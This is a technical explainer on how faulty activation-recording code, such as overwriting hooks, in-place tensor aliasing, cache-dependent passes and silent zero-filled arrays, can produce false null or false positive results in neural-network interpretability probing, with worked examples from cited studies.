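# Activation extraction errors and false null results in neural network interpretability

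## How activations are collected and how a null result can be false

An activation extraction error is a fault in the code that records a neural network's hidden activations, the vectors that the network computes while it processes an input. The fault makes the recorded activations differ from those the researchers report analysing. Much of interpretability, the field that studies what networks learn and why they behave as they do, relies on these activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe research, most active between 2016 and 2019, on whether properties such as syntactic category or sentence length could be extracted from a layer's activations. In many later studies, researchers asked the same kind of question about matters of AI safety.

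If the recording code saves the wrong values, a test on them may find nothing, and researchers may then report that a property is absent from activations that nobody examined. Often this is a silent failure, in which the program finishes without an error message and the stored array has a sensible shape and plausible-looking values. The failure can occur at almost any point between the input and the published claim.

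### From an input to a stored vector

Most of the networks studied are transformers, the design behind current language models. Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then transforms the vector at each position separately. One run of an input through the whole stack is called a forward pass.

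Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. In the terminology of the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles, the running total is the residual stream: the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Writing x₀ for the embedding at one token position and fᵢ for what layer i adds there, the stream after layer n is

xₙ = x₀ + f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ

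Information that one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. So x₂₀ can contain something that layer 3 wrote, while f₂₀ contains only what layer 20 adds. "The activation at layer 20" could mean either. A study that stores one and describes the other has an extraction error, even though every stored number is a real activation.

Researchers commonly collect these vectors with hooks. In PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, a forward hook is a function that a user attaches to a module, which is any named part of the network. The hook runs just after the module computes its output. A forward pre-hook runs just before and can access the input. Either kind can return a changed value, which the rest of the computation then uses. A hook meant only for reading can therefore alter the network by accident, and a hook left in place after one experiment keeps running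 in the next.

The Kempner Institute's *kempnerforge.model.hooks* is a tool for extracting activations. The user supplies a list of module names, such as the attention block of layer 0, and runs the model. For each name, the tool returns an array with axes for the inputs in the batch, token positions and vector width. If the hook captured nothing, the tool returns `None`, and later code that expects numbers will usually crash, but there is no such warning if the hook is on the wrong module.

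*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tests whether the hidden states of an AI agent, a model that works through a task over many turns, carry information about the outcome before the task ends. The researchers cut each recorded run after the agent's first, third, fifth or tenth turn. They then ran the model again on everything up to the cut and kept the last token's hidden state, a vector of 2,048 numbers, at layers 10, 20, 30 and 40 of the model's 40 layers. The claim depends on using the right run, cut, token and layer, but a mistake in any of them would still produce a vector of the same size.

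### Text generation in passes

A language model can process a fixed text in one forward pass, but it needs many to generate new text because it predicts one token at a time and each prediction depends on all the tokens before it.

The passes differ in size because of how the attention block works. It computes a query, a key and a value for each token position. The network compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far and uses the matches to weight their values. A mask stops any position from drawing on later ones. Hugging Face's *Caching* explains that a token's representation therefore stays the same when later tokens arrive, so software can store its keys and values once and reuse them. With this key-value cache, the attention computation for each new token grows linearly with sequence length instead of quadratically.

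In *kv cache*, Raschka works through the prompt "Time flies". The first pass processes both prompt tokens, stores their keys and values at every attention layer, and predicts the next token. If that token is "fast", the input to the second pass can be just "fast" and the cache. The example loop in the Hugging Face documentation works the same way. It generates ten tokens with ten calls to the model, the first on the whole prompt and the other nine on one new token each.

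Hooks fire on each of those calls. With a prompt of 100 tokens and ten generated tokens, a hook on a given layer fires ten times. It receives 100 vectors the first time and one vector each time after that. The tenth generated token never passes through the network, because generation stops once the model has produced it. The cache holds only keys and values, which are projections computed inside the attention blocks, so any residual stream vectors that the hook's code did not save are lost. Code that writes every firing to the same place keeps only the last, as the recording code in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) does for a robot-control model.

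A recurrent network calls the same component at every position in a sequence, so a hook on that component fires repeatedly. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), a library for reading and overwriting activations, keeps a state variable for each hook so that the hook acts only at the position the user chose. With a plain hook, the user has to track the position in their own code.

### From stored vectors to a claim

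After saving the vectors to disk, the researcher pairs each one with a label, such as whether the run succeeded or failed. The pairing relies on order or on identifiers. If it relies on order and the labels are sorted differently from the vectors, vectors can get the wrong labels even though the activations are unchanged.

The usual test is then a probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets it out formally. A model f, already trained, produces a representation f_l(x) of input x at layer l. A separate classifier g learns to predict some property z from f_l(x), and the researcher reports how well g does on a labelled dataset. In the agent study g is a linear logistic probe, which computes

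p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the stored vector, w a learned list of weights and b a learned constant. The probe can only add up weighted coordinates, and the researchers chose it for that reason: a more powerful classifier might work out the answer for itself. They also kept all runs of the same task together when splitting the data into training and test parts, so that a probe could not score well by recognising tasks it had already met.

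Researchers often evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe that predicts failure gives two failed runs scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two successful runs scores of 0.6 and 0.1. The failed run scores higher in three of the four failed-successful pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

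A probe's high score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Belinkov describes control tasks in which Hewitt and Liang gave the probe randomised labels that it could learn only by memorising. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real labels minus its score on the random ones. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity, and non-linear probes low selectivity. Such controls guard against crediting the network with what the probe itself learned.

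Even a sound probe shows only that information is present. Activation patching tests whether the network uses it. Researchers run the network on one input, say "The capital of Spain is", but replace a chosen activation with its value from a run on "The capital of Italy is", and measure how the output changes. The two tests can disagree. Wu and colleagues looked for the gender of a name in the language model Pythia-6.9B. A linear probe reached 100% accuracy at almost every place they tried, while a trained form of patching found far fewer places that mattered to the model's choice of pronoun. An extraction error in either run can affect patching, since the replacement value has to come from the right place in one and go into the right place in the other.

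### Three ways to a false null

A null result is a finding of "no effect" or "not represented", and it is false when the effect or representation exists. Belinkov observes that researchers commonly take a low probing score to mean that the property is missing from the representation or is not usable there, and quotes a 2018 paper by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema which says that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model has trained on its own test questions, treats a negative result as weak evidence of absence, which shows only that no linear probe could decode the property at the chosen extraction point. Even this conclusion holds only if the stored vectors came from that point.

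*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) tested whether probes could find the step at which a model's written reasoning goes wrong, and the probes did not find it. For about half of the reasoning traces, however, the code read the final step's hidden state from a position in an earlier step. The researchers did not repeat the scoring with corrected positions, so it is not yet known whether the null result is false. They limit their result to the hidden states as stored and say that the states may still carry the signal.

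A null can also be false when every stored value is correct. The test may be too weak because it has too few examples, too much noise, or a measure that would miss a signal of the expected size. The test may also not match the claim. Suppose a property holds when exactly one of two features is present, and the network stores those features as two separate coordinates. The coordinates fully determine the property, but a linear probe on them can do no better than chance when the four combinations are equally common. It would then be wrong to conclude that the network does not represent the property, even though no linear probe finds it. Probing at a layer before the network has computed the property leads to the same mistake.

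An AUROC of 0.5 looks the same in all of these cases. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a paper on modelling emotional responses to audio, makes this point about physiological data, where a failed measurement and a missing effect "produce the same number". The cases need different remedies. More data helps a weak test, but if the array was filled from the wrong token, more data only makes the false null look more precise.

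### How much a null result is worth

A short calculation shows how far a possible extraction error should lower confidence in a null. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that before the study the chance that a signal exists is 0.5. The test has a power of 0.9, meaning that it detects a real signal 90% of the time, and a false-positive rate of 0.05. A null then turns up with probability 0.95 if there is no signal and 0.10 if there is one. By Bayes' rule,

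P(no signal | null) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.475 / 0.525 ≈ 0.90

Now add a 20% chance that the extraction is broken, and assume that a test on broken data behaves as if no signal existed. If a signal does exist, the probability of a null rises to 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.27, and

P(no signal | null) = 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.475 / 0.610 ≈ 0.78

A 20% risk that the extraction is broken raises the chance that the null is wrong from about one in ten to more than one in five. A more powerful test would help only a little. With perfect power and the same 20% risk, the probability that the null is correct reaches only 0.83, whereas cutting the risk to 2% and leaving the power at 0.9 brings it back to 0.89. On these assumptions, a null result also raises the probability that the extraction is broken from 0.20 to 0.31. A positive result would lower it to below 0.03.

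The 20% is an assumption, and the true rate in interpretability may be quite different. For comparison, *There must be an error here!* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) cites a mass replication that found at least one coding error in a quarter of recent studies from leading economics and political science journals. Most of these errors may not have invalidated the results.

Researchers arguably debug less when they get a null result, even if a null is a reason to suspect the code. A surprising positive result is a definite finding that colleagues will try to reproduce or build on, and some of its details can look wrong, such as a signal in a layer where none should be. A probe that scores 0.5 offers little to inspect, and researchers can conclude that the network does not represent the feature and stop there.

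Ferman and Finamor measured something close to this in a randomised experiment among applicants for research posts at the World Bank. The applicants read about six trials of a kind of teaching programme, all with positive effects, and then analysed invented data on a similar one. Missing test scores were coded as 99, which was documented in the accompanying dictionary. Applicants who left the 99s in got either a clearly positive effect or a clearly negative one, depending on which version of the data they had received. The mistake was spotted by 7.8% of applicants when it led to the expected positive effect, and by about 1.4 percentage points more, an increase of almost a fifth, when it led to the unexpected negative one.

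That difference is fragile, because its two-sided p-value is about 0.05 and it relies on a second question that the researchers had not planned to use. The comparison they registered in advance gave a difference of 1.0 point with a p-value of 0.61. The experiment also compared expected with unexpected results, whereas the argument about debugging concerns null and positive results. A team that was counting on a signal would find a null surprising and might well check its code, so the danger is greater where everyone expects a null. Ferman and Finamor conjecture that errors go unnoticed in placebo tests, in which researchers look for an effect that should not exist and are content not to find it. More than nine in ten applicants missed the error whichever way the result pointed, and this low detection rate may matter more than the difference.

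The experiment also shows that an error can create a false effect. The programme had an effect of about zero with the 99s removed, but leaving them in produced an effect of roughly 0.15 standard deviations, positive or negative. Extraction errors can also create false effects. If the code reads one token too late, after the answer has appeared in the text, a probe can pick up the answer itself, and the study will wrongly report that the network "knew" it in advance. If failed runs are longer than successful ones, a probe may be detecting length, so the agent study compares its probes with a baseline that uses only token position and the number of turns. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports an apparent difference between two models that arose because both were measured at a layer past the point where one model's output was already determined.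 The calculation above excludes such cases because it assumes that broken data always looks like no signal. If a fault could leak the label into the stored vectors, a positive result should be given less weight too.

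## Activations overwritten or kept for only some timesteps

A hook that writes every forward pass to the same place keeps only the last vector. That vector is a real activation from the right module, so nothing about it looks wrong, but it is a mistake to treat it as a record of the whole output.

Dipesh Tharu Mahato and Rachel Ren used a recorder of this kind in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*. Their main result is positive, and they report no false null from the recorder. They state exactly which pass they keep, so readers can work out what the same recorder would miss in a study with a null result.

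### The OpenVLA recorder

OpenVLA is a seven-billion-parameter vision-language-action model that takes a camera image and a written instruction and produces commands for a robot arm. Like a language model, it generates one token per decoding pass, and each action is a short series of tokens. The robot then moves, and the model receives a new camera image and generates the next action. Each round is called an environment step and contains several decoding passes.

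Mahato and Ren wanted to know whether OpenVLA's activations give a warning before the robot fails. They recorded from an MLP block, which expands the vector at each token position to a larger width, transforms it, and shrinks it back to the width of the residual stream. A module called `down_proj` does the shrinking, and they attached a forward pre-hook to it. For one layer, the vector they store is

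h_{e,t} = (1/q_P) · Σⱼ A_{e,t,j}^{(P)},  j = 1, …, q_P

where e is the episode (one attempt at a task), t the environment step, P the final decoding pass and q_P the number of token positions in that pass. The array A has one row per position. Passes 1 to P − 1 do not appear in the formula because the hook has already overwritten them. With key-value caching, q_P is usually 1, so the average covers a single vector and changes nothing.

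In code, the difference between keeping the last pass and keeping them all is very small:

```python
# keeps only the last pass
store = {}
def keep_last(module, inputs):
    store["layer16"] = inputs[0].detach().clone()

# keeps every pass
store = {"layer16": []}
def keep_all(module, inputs):
    store["layer16"].append(inputs[0].detach().clone())
```

The first function assigns to a dictionary key, overwriting its previous value. The second appends to a list, which the user has to join afterwards and empty before the next action. If the list isn't emptied, the record of one environment step will begin with the vectors from the previous one. Both functions run without an error message. On a task with a one-token answer, there is only one pass, so both store the same numbers, and a quick trial on multiple-choice questions would not reveal the difference.

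Suppose the prompt has 20 tokens and the model generates seven. The last generated token never enters the network, so the seven passes cover 20 + 6 = 26 positions. `keep_all` stores 26 vectors. `keep_last` stores only the vector at the sixth generated token, from which the network predicts the seventh, so it keeps nothing from the prompt positions. A real OpenVLA prompt also contains camera image features, so `keep_last` probably stores an even smaller share of the vectors.

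The formula also gives a different vector with caching off. Each pass then reprocesses the entire sequence, so the last pass covers all 26 positions and the average mixes prompt tokens with action tokens. Two laboratories could run identical recording code with different cache settings and analyse different quantities under the same name.

Some software libraries overwrite activations by design. The Kempner Institute's *Extract activations for interpretability* describes a tool whose `get` function returns the last activation captured for a layer, which each new forward pass replaces. This is convenient for someone who runs one prompt at a time and reads the result after each run. But if the tool stays on while the model generates ten tokens and the user calls `get` at the end, it returns only the activation from the tenth pass. According to the guide, if the program hits an error before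 the user removes the hooks, they stay on the model and keep capturing into the old store. A later, unrelated run can then replace the activations of an earlier one.

If the text a language model generated was saved, a researcher can recover the missing activations by running the prompt and generated tokens through the network again in a single pass and recording every position. Later tokens do not affect earlier positions, so the values match those computed during generation, apart from rounding. A robot policy also needs the camera image. Mahato and Ren describe a log of actions, outcomes and activations for each environment step but do not mention images, so they would probably have to run the robot simulation again to recover the other decoding passes.

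### Input or output of the projection

The description of the OpenVLA recorder doesn't settle whether the stored vector is the input or the output of `down_proj`. The introduction and the caption of the pipeline diagram describe it as the input, and the hook is also described as capturing the expanded state before the module shrinks it. However, the sentence that defines A for the formula describes it as the module's output. The text refers readers to the appendix for the implementation, but the appendix covers the failure labels, probe fitting and warning system without describing the hook.

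The saved arrays probably hold the projection's input rather than its output, because a pre-hook runs before its module has produced any output. Their width would show which one was saved, since the input is wider than the output.

The ambiguity matters more for a null result than for a positive one. The projection multiplies its input m by a fixed matrix W, so a linear probe on the output computes w·(Wm). This equals (Wᵀw)·m, which is a linear probe on the input. Given enough data, a linear probe on the input can therefore find everything that one on the output can. The reverse is false, because projecting a vector to a smaller width discards some of its directions. If a study stored the output but reported a null result for the input, the projection could have removed the information.

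### What the OpenVLA probes found

Mahato and Ren ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks from LIBERO-10, a set of long manipulation tasks, with 20 trials per task in each condition. The robot succeeded in 57 of 100 episodes with clear images and in 17 of 100 with a black rectangle over part of the image. They then asked whether a probe could identify which environment steps in the failed episodes were among the last 15 before the logged failure.

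| Method | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe, AUROC | 0.952 | 0.801 | 0.972 |
| Difference of episode means, AUROC | 0.666 | 0.585 | 0.654 |

A baseline that ignores activations and instead measures how much the model's actions vary when the image shifts slightly scored 0.496. So the final decoding pass contains information that a linear probe can use.

It remains uncertain what the probe detects, for reasons unrelated to the hook. The fitting and evaluation runs used the same tasks, starting states and random seed, so the probe was tested on near-copies of the episodes it was fitted on. Mahato and Ren therefore claim only that the states are separable in retrospect, not that the probe can predict failure in new episodes. The steps just before a failure may also come late in an episode, so the probe may be detecting how far the task has progressed. When they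 applied the layer-16 probe without refitting to episodes with a shifted camera image, its AUROC fell to 0.689. The probe was also noisy as an alarm, going off 3.32 times per episode in runs with clear images.

The overwriting makes the weaker results ambiguous. Layer 10 may carry less information about coming failure than layer 16, or it may carry as much in an earlier pass that the recorder dropped. The 0.689 is ambiguous for the same reason. Mahato and Ren did not compare passes, so their data cannot show which explanation is correct.

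They also made a small mistake of another kind, which can be corrected from the saved data. They fitted the probe to a window of 20 environment steps before failure but scored it on a window of 15. Since they saved the activations and failure times for every environment step, they note that anyone with the data can refit the probe to the right window without new runs. The decoding passes that the hook discarded can't be recovered from the same files.

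### From a dropped pass to a false null

The effect of dropping a pass depends on which passes carry the signal. Suppose a network makes ten passes per output and only one carries the signal. In that pass, the average scores of positive and negative cases are two standard deviations apart (d′ = 2). The scores are normally distributed, and every pass has the same amount of noise, independent of the others.

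If we draw one positive and one negative case at random, the difference between their scores has mean d′ and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For the right pass this is Φ(1.41) ≈ 0.92, a strong result.

Suppose the researcher averages all ten passes. Nine of them contribute only noise, so the separation between the means falls from 2 to 0.2. Averaging also reduces the noise from 1 to 1/√10 ≈ 0.32, so d′ is 0.2/0.32 ≈ 0.63 and the AUROC is 0.67. If the hook instead keeps only the last pass, and that pass has no signal, then d′ is 0 and the AUROC is 0.50.

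More data can make the signal in the average detectable. With 20 positive and 20 negative cases, an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.09 when no signal exists, so a score of 0.67 is less than two standard errors above chance and a study would often miss it. With 200 of each, the standard error falls to about 0.03 and the signal is easy to detect. The expected score for the last pass stays at 0.50 however many cases the researcher adds.

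The assumption of independent noise favours averaging. Activations in neighbouring passes may well be similar, and if the noise were identical in all ten passes, averaging would not reduce it at all, so d′ would be 0.2 and the AUROC 0.56. A probe given all ten vectors concatenated avoids this problem because it can learn to weight the right pass, but it has ten times as many weights to fit and needs more examples.

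Assuming that the last pass has no signal is too pessimistic for many real cases. In a transformer, each pass can use the keys and values of earlier tokens, so some information usually carries forward. If a quarter of the separation survived into the last pass, d′ would be 0.5 and the AUROC 0.64. If the signal were equally strong in every pass, the last one would serve as well as any other single pass. The risk of a false null is greatest for properties that matter only briefly. For example, a robot policy may select which object to reach for while generating the first numbers of an action, and that information may matter little by the last number. A probe on the last pass could then find nothing, and a paper could wrongly report that the policy does not represent its target.

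### Keeping every denoising step

Other robot policies produce an action by denoising. They start with random values for a block of future movements and refine them over a fixed number of denoising steps, running the action network once per step. A hook on that network fires at every denoising step, so a recorder that overwrites earlier activations would keep only those from the last step, when the action is almost finished.

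Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this error in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* by recording activations at all four denoising steps of GR00T N1.5, a robot model from NVIDIA. For each action request, they save one array with axes for denoising step, layer, token position and vector width. Its shape is 4 × 16 × 49 × 1,536, or about 4.8 million numbers. If a hook had overwritten the first three steps, the first axis would be missing or have length 1, so anyone who knew the number of steps could detect the error from the array's shape.

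Miao and colleagues average over the 49 token positions before their analysis. Under the assumptions of the example above, the AUROC for a signal with d′ = 2 at only one of those positions would drop to about 0.58. But they average after storing the activations, so a researcher who suspects that averaging hid a signal can still check each position in the saved array.

The same team worked with π0.5, a model that takes ten denoising steps. Their first recorder, which they used for the main analysis, saved all ten. A second version can also save attention weights, which take up more space, so by default it records only steps 0, 4 and 9, though the model still runs all ten. This choice is documented, but it limits what can be concluded from a null result. If a signal occurred in only one step, and each step was equally likely, the recording would miss it 70% of the time.

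The second recorder also saves a conditioning vector from step 0 only. This vector adjusts the action network's layers according to the robot's state and the current point in the denoising schedule. Miao and colleagues justify saving only one by noting that the vector is deterministic given the observation and the noise. A researcher can therefore recompute it for the other steps. The vector changes between steps because its input includes the point in the schedule, so using the step-0 vector for all ten steps would be wrong.

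Because Miao and colleagues had activations from every denoising step, they could compare steering with one matrix for all steps against steering with a separate matrix for each. Each matrix is fitted to successful and failed attempts, and multiplying a layer's activations by it pushes the robot towards success. On the LIBERO-10 tasks, π0.5 succeeded on average 76% of the time with the shared matrix and 80% with separate ones. On a set of kitchen tasks, GR00T N1.5 succeeded 75% of the time with the shared matrix and 71% with separate ones. These small, inconsistent differences suggest that the information useful for this kind of steering is not confined to one denoising step. The result could be different for a property that the network uses more briefly.

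Limited storage can justify keeping fewer activations. The Kempner Institute calculates that one layer's output for 16 texts of 4,096 tokens each, at a vector width of 4,096, takes about one gigabyte. Its guide suggests recording three to five layers, and keeping only the final token if that is all the analysis needs. Discarding the rest does no harm if researchers do it knowingly and limit their claims to the activations they kept.

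### Hooks that act only on the prompt

A recorder can also save activations from only the first forward pass. This happens when the code removes the hook after the prompt is processed, or when a condition in the hook skips later passes.

Skipping one-position inputs is sometimes correct. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of how written-out reasoning affects a model's ability to follow instructions, uses activation patching to replace a module's prompt activations in a run that then generates up to 4,096 tokens. The hook fires on every pass but skips inputs exactly one position long, so it changes only the prompt pass. Without this condition, it would copy the saved prompt activations onto every generated token and corrupt the rest of the text.

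The same condition in a recorder discards all the generated positions. With a prompt of 100 tokens and an answer of 500, the network processes 599 positions, and the recorder keeps only the 100 from the prompt. The model computes those activations before it chooses any of the answer's tokens, so they cannot reflect an error it makes at token 300 or its reaction to that error. A researcher who used such a recorder to test whether a model registers its own mistakes would probably find nothing and might conclude that the model does not register them.

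The condition also depends on caching. Without a cache, every pass processes more than one position, so a hook written this way would act on all of them.

An intervention applied only to the prompt still affects generation, because layers above the altered one compute their keys and values from the altered vectors, and the cache passes these on to every later token. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested whether language models can report changes to their own activations. He altered a model's activations with hooks and asked it whether anything had changed. The answers were no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs. Ferrara states that in models that reuse cached states, the hooks modify the processing of the prompt but not the later generation steps. In one of the two conditions, they act again while the model reads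 the question about its own state.

The null result covers only changes made while a model processes its input, so it doesn't show what the model would report if the change also applied to each token as it generated its answer. Ferrara discloses this limit. A linear probe on the same activations could tell altered runs from unaltered ones with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, which is good evidence that the intervention reached the network.

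### Stored values that change afterwards

A hook can run at the right time and append correctly to a list, but still end up with the wrong numbers. A PyTorch tensor, or array, refers to numbers stored elsewhere in memory, and two tensors can share the same memory. If a hook saves a tensor without copying its numbers, and the network later changes those numbers in place, the saved tensor changes too.

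A hook might save a residual stream tensor that holds [1, 2] just before the next layer adds [3, −1]. If the model's code reads `h = h + f`, PyTorch writes the sum to new memory and the saved tensor still holds [1, 2]. If the code reads `h += f`, PyTorch overwrites the old values and the saved tensor now holds [4, 1]. The network computes the same result either way, so whether the error occurs depends on a detail of the model's code that its user may never have read.

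In a model that updates the whole stream in place, the saved tensors for layers 1 to n would all point to the same memory and contain xₙ, the final value. A probe would then give the same score at every layer. If a later layer removes a feature that layer 5 wrote, probing layer 5 gives a false null. If layer 20 is the first to compute a feature, probing layer 1 gives a false positive.

Researchers often call `.detach()` on a tensor before saving it, but this does not make a copy. It returns a tensor that is separated from PyTorch's record of how to compute gradients. According to PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.detach*, the returned tensor shares its storage with the original, so in-place changes to either are visible in both. If the recording code subtracts the mean from a saved tensor in place while the network is still running, it also changes the activation that the network is about to use. Such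 changes may trigger errors in correctness checks, according to the same documentation, but these checks protect gradient calculations, so researchers who only run the network forwards may get no warning.

`.clone()` copies a tensor. PyTorch's *torch.clone* page describes the result as a copy of the input, and its *Function torch::stable::clone* page, which covers a C++ version, specifies that the copy has a new memory location. A clone stays connected to the gradient record, which can fill up memory over a long run, so the usual combination is `.detach().clone()`. The hooks in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from corrupted inputs, detach and clone every tensor they capture. The stated purpose is to avoid keeping the gradient record, which detaching alone would do, but cloning also protects the captured values from being overwritten.

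Many recorders use `.detach().cpu()` instead, which normally copies the numbers from the graphics processor (GPU) to the computer's main memory. But if the tensor is already in main memory, the call returns the original object without copying it, according to PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.cpu*. The same recording code can therefore be safe on a GPU and unsafe on a laptop without one. Miao and colleagues use `.detach().cpu()` in their hooks, and GR00T N1.5 ran on a GPU, so its saved values were separate copies.

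The copy also has to be made inside the hook. The Kempner Institute recommends calling `clone()` on a stored activation to keep it for later, but its example does so after the forward pass has finished. This protects the values from the next pass but would not undo changes that later layers made during the same pass. On a machine without a GPU, the tool's own `.detach().cpu()` makes no copy, so a model with in-place updates could still overwrite the stored values before they are cloned.

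PyTorch's `non_blocking=True` setting lets a program continue before a copy from the GPU is complete. In *Should we set non_blocking to True?*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, one user asks why a copied tensor does not equal its original. Another replies that the CPU may have started reading before the data arrived, perhaps while the new memory still held zeros. A post in a second thread, *Non-blocking device to host transfer*, recommends calling a synchronisation function, which waits for the copy to finish, before using the tensor. These explanations come from users and have less authority than the documentation. Such an error would depend on timing, so it might appear in one run and not in the next.

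The second thread also discusses copying into a preallocated block of main memory. If a hook reuses one block for every pass and appends it to a list each time, the list will have the right length, but every entry will be the same block, holding the values of the last pass. In the seven-pass generation above, a check for seven entries would succeed even though the values from the first six passes had been overwritten.

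### The lack of a published reversal

Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no published null result that turned positive once researchers fixed an overwriting hook or recorded the missing timesteps. Such a case would be the clearest proof that these faults matter. The searches did not cover discussion forums, where people may be more willing to describe their bugs.

The absence of reports is weak evidence about how often such faults occur. Some teams may never notice an overwritten buffer, and those that notice before publication will fix it and may not mention it. Outsiders also have difficulty reanalyzing the data, because the missing passes are not in the saved files. The faults may still be common but rarely change a conclusion, as the high AUROC from OpenVLA's last pass would suggest for signals that persist.

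The closest published case of a reversed null result, in *Phase Space Attention* (2026), involved an error in the analysis code, not a loss of recorded values. The code subtracted one infinite number from another and recorded the undefined result as zero, so the earlier analysis would have reported a correlation of 0. After a correction, the correlation on the same trained weights was between 0.998 and 0.9994.

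## Hooks and analyses that turn failures into zeros

The zero correlation in *Phase Space Attention* stood in for an undefined number. Programmers often use zero as a placeholder, filling an array with zeros before any data arrive or making zero the default when a lookup finds nothing. This is risky in interpretability because zero is also a meaningful result. An effect of zero means an intervention did nothing, and a correlation of zero means two quantities have no linear relation.

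### A hook that never runs

In *Before the First Token*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model's activations show that it is about to answer a question wrongly. They gave 552 factual questions to seven models with 117 million to about 7 billion parameters. For each answer, they recorded the residual stream at five positions, starting just before the first answer token. They then trained linear probes on these recordings to separate right answers from wrong ones.

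Roy and colleagues used TransformerLens, a library that gives access to the residual stream at each layer, for the five smaller models. For Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B they attached their own hooks, so their code had to find the layers first. Model families keep their layers under different names: `model.gpt_neox.layers` in Pythia, `model.model.layers` in Qwen2 and `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2. They say that code that always used the Qwen2 path would have silently returned zeros for Pythia-6.9B. Pythia-6.9B was also the only model they report having to rerun after fixing the hook registration, so the fault probably did occur in an early run. They don't say how they noticed it.

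A wrong path does not produce zeros by itself, because Python normally stops with an error when a name does not exist. Something in the surrounding code has to hide the error. This invented example would do it:

```python
acts = torch.zeros(n_questions, n_layers, width)
layers = getattr(getattr(model, "model", None), "layers", [])
for i, layer in enumerate(layers):
    layer.register_forward_hook(save_to(acts, i))
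```

The second line looks for `model.model.layers` and returns an empty list if it finds nothing. On Pythia the list is empty, so the loop attaches no hooks. The model still answers every question normally, and the program saves an array of the right shape that contains only zeros.

Roy and colleagues fixed the fault by choosing the path according to the model's architecture. That works for the families they listed, but a new family could bring the problem back. Stopping the program when the number of hooks differs from the number of layers would be safer. Filling the array with NaN ("not a number") instead of zeros would also help, because they used scikit-learn for their probes, and its logistic regression rejects inputs that contain NaN.

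They also blame silent hook failures on automatic device placement (`device_map="auto"`), which lets Hugging Face's Accelerate library decide which processor holds each part of a model. They say that Accelerate marks the model as dispatched and forbids later `.to()` calls, which move a model to another device, and that hooks then fail silently.

That explanation is doubtful. Accelerate warns users who try to move a dispatched model, and it raises an error if part of the model is stored off the GPU, but both responses are visible and neither disables a hook. PyTorch runs a forward hook whenever its module computes an output, wherever the weights are. Pythia-6.9B also needs only about 14 gigabytes in half precision, so it would have fitted on the study's single 48-gigabyte card without being split. Qwen2.5-7B, which they loaded in the same way, did not need a second run. A failed `.to()` call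 could still leave zeros if other code caught the error and continued, but the wrong module path explains more of what they report.

### What a probe does with constant inputs

A probe trained on all-zero activations still returns a score. When the stored vector h is zero for every question, the logistic probe's output depends only on its constant b, so every question gets the same probability p. This also happens with non-zero activations that don't vary with the prompt, because the dot product w·h of the probe's weights and the activations is then constant.

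On TriviaQA, a set of 500 trivia questions, Pythia-6.9B answered 39% correctly and 61% wrongly. When a probe for wrong answers receives only zeros, its best-fitting bias is b = ln(0.61 / 0.39) ≈ 0.45, so it assigns every answer a probability p = 0.61 of being wrong. Because this is above 0.5, the probe labels every answer as wrong and is right 61% of the time.

The problem is visible in the AUROC, which is exactly 0.5. The 305 wrong answers and 195 right ones form 59,475 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The probe gives both answers in every pair the same score, and standard software counts a tie as half.

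The right baseline for the probe's 61% accuracy is the share of the larger class, which is also 61%. A researcher who looked only at accuracy could mistake this result for a weak signal, because with 500 questions it is almost five standard errors above 50% and so highly significant in a test against coin-flipping. Control tasks with randomised labels would also reveal the error, provided the random labels keep the 61:39 split. With an even split, the control would score about 50%, and the probe would appear to have a selectivity of 11 percentage points.

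Constant inputs can produce a trend in probe scores. The table below shows what a probe would score if every hook had failed, based on the share of all 552 questions that each Pythia model answered correctly.

| Model | Correct answers | Accuracy of a probe on zeros | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 9.6% | 90.4% | 0.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 21.0% | 79.0% | 0.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0.5 |
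| Pythia-6.9B | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0.5 |

A graph of the accuracies would show only that larger models answer more questions correctly, though it would look as if wrong answers became harder to detect as models grow. Roy and colleagues used AUROC as their main measure, partly because it is robust to unequal class sizes.

Even AUROC can mislead if researchers pool scores from different rounds of cross-validation, in which they repeatedly train a probe on part of the data and test it on the rest. Suppose they hold out one of 500 answers at a time, and the probe's score for it is just the share of wrong answers among the 499 it trained on. When the held-out answer is wrong, 304 of the other 499 are wrong, so it scores 0.609. When the held-out answer is right, 305 of the others are wrong, so it scores 0.611. Every wrong answer then scores slightly below every right one, and the pooled AUROC is 0.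 Researchers can avoid this by calculating AUROC separately within larger test groups and averaging the results.

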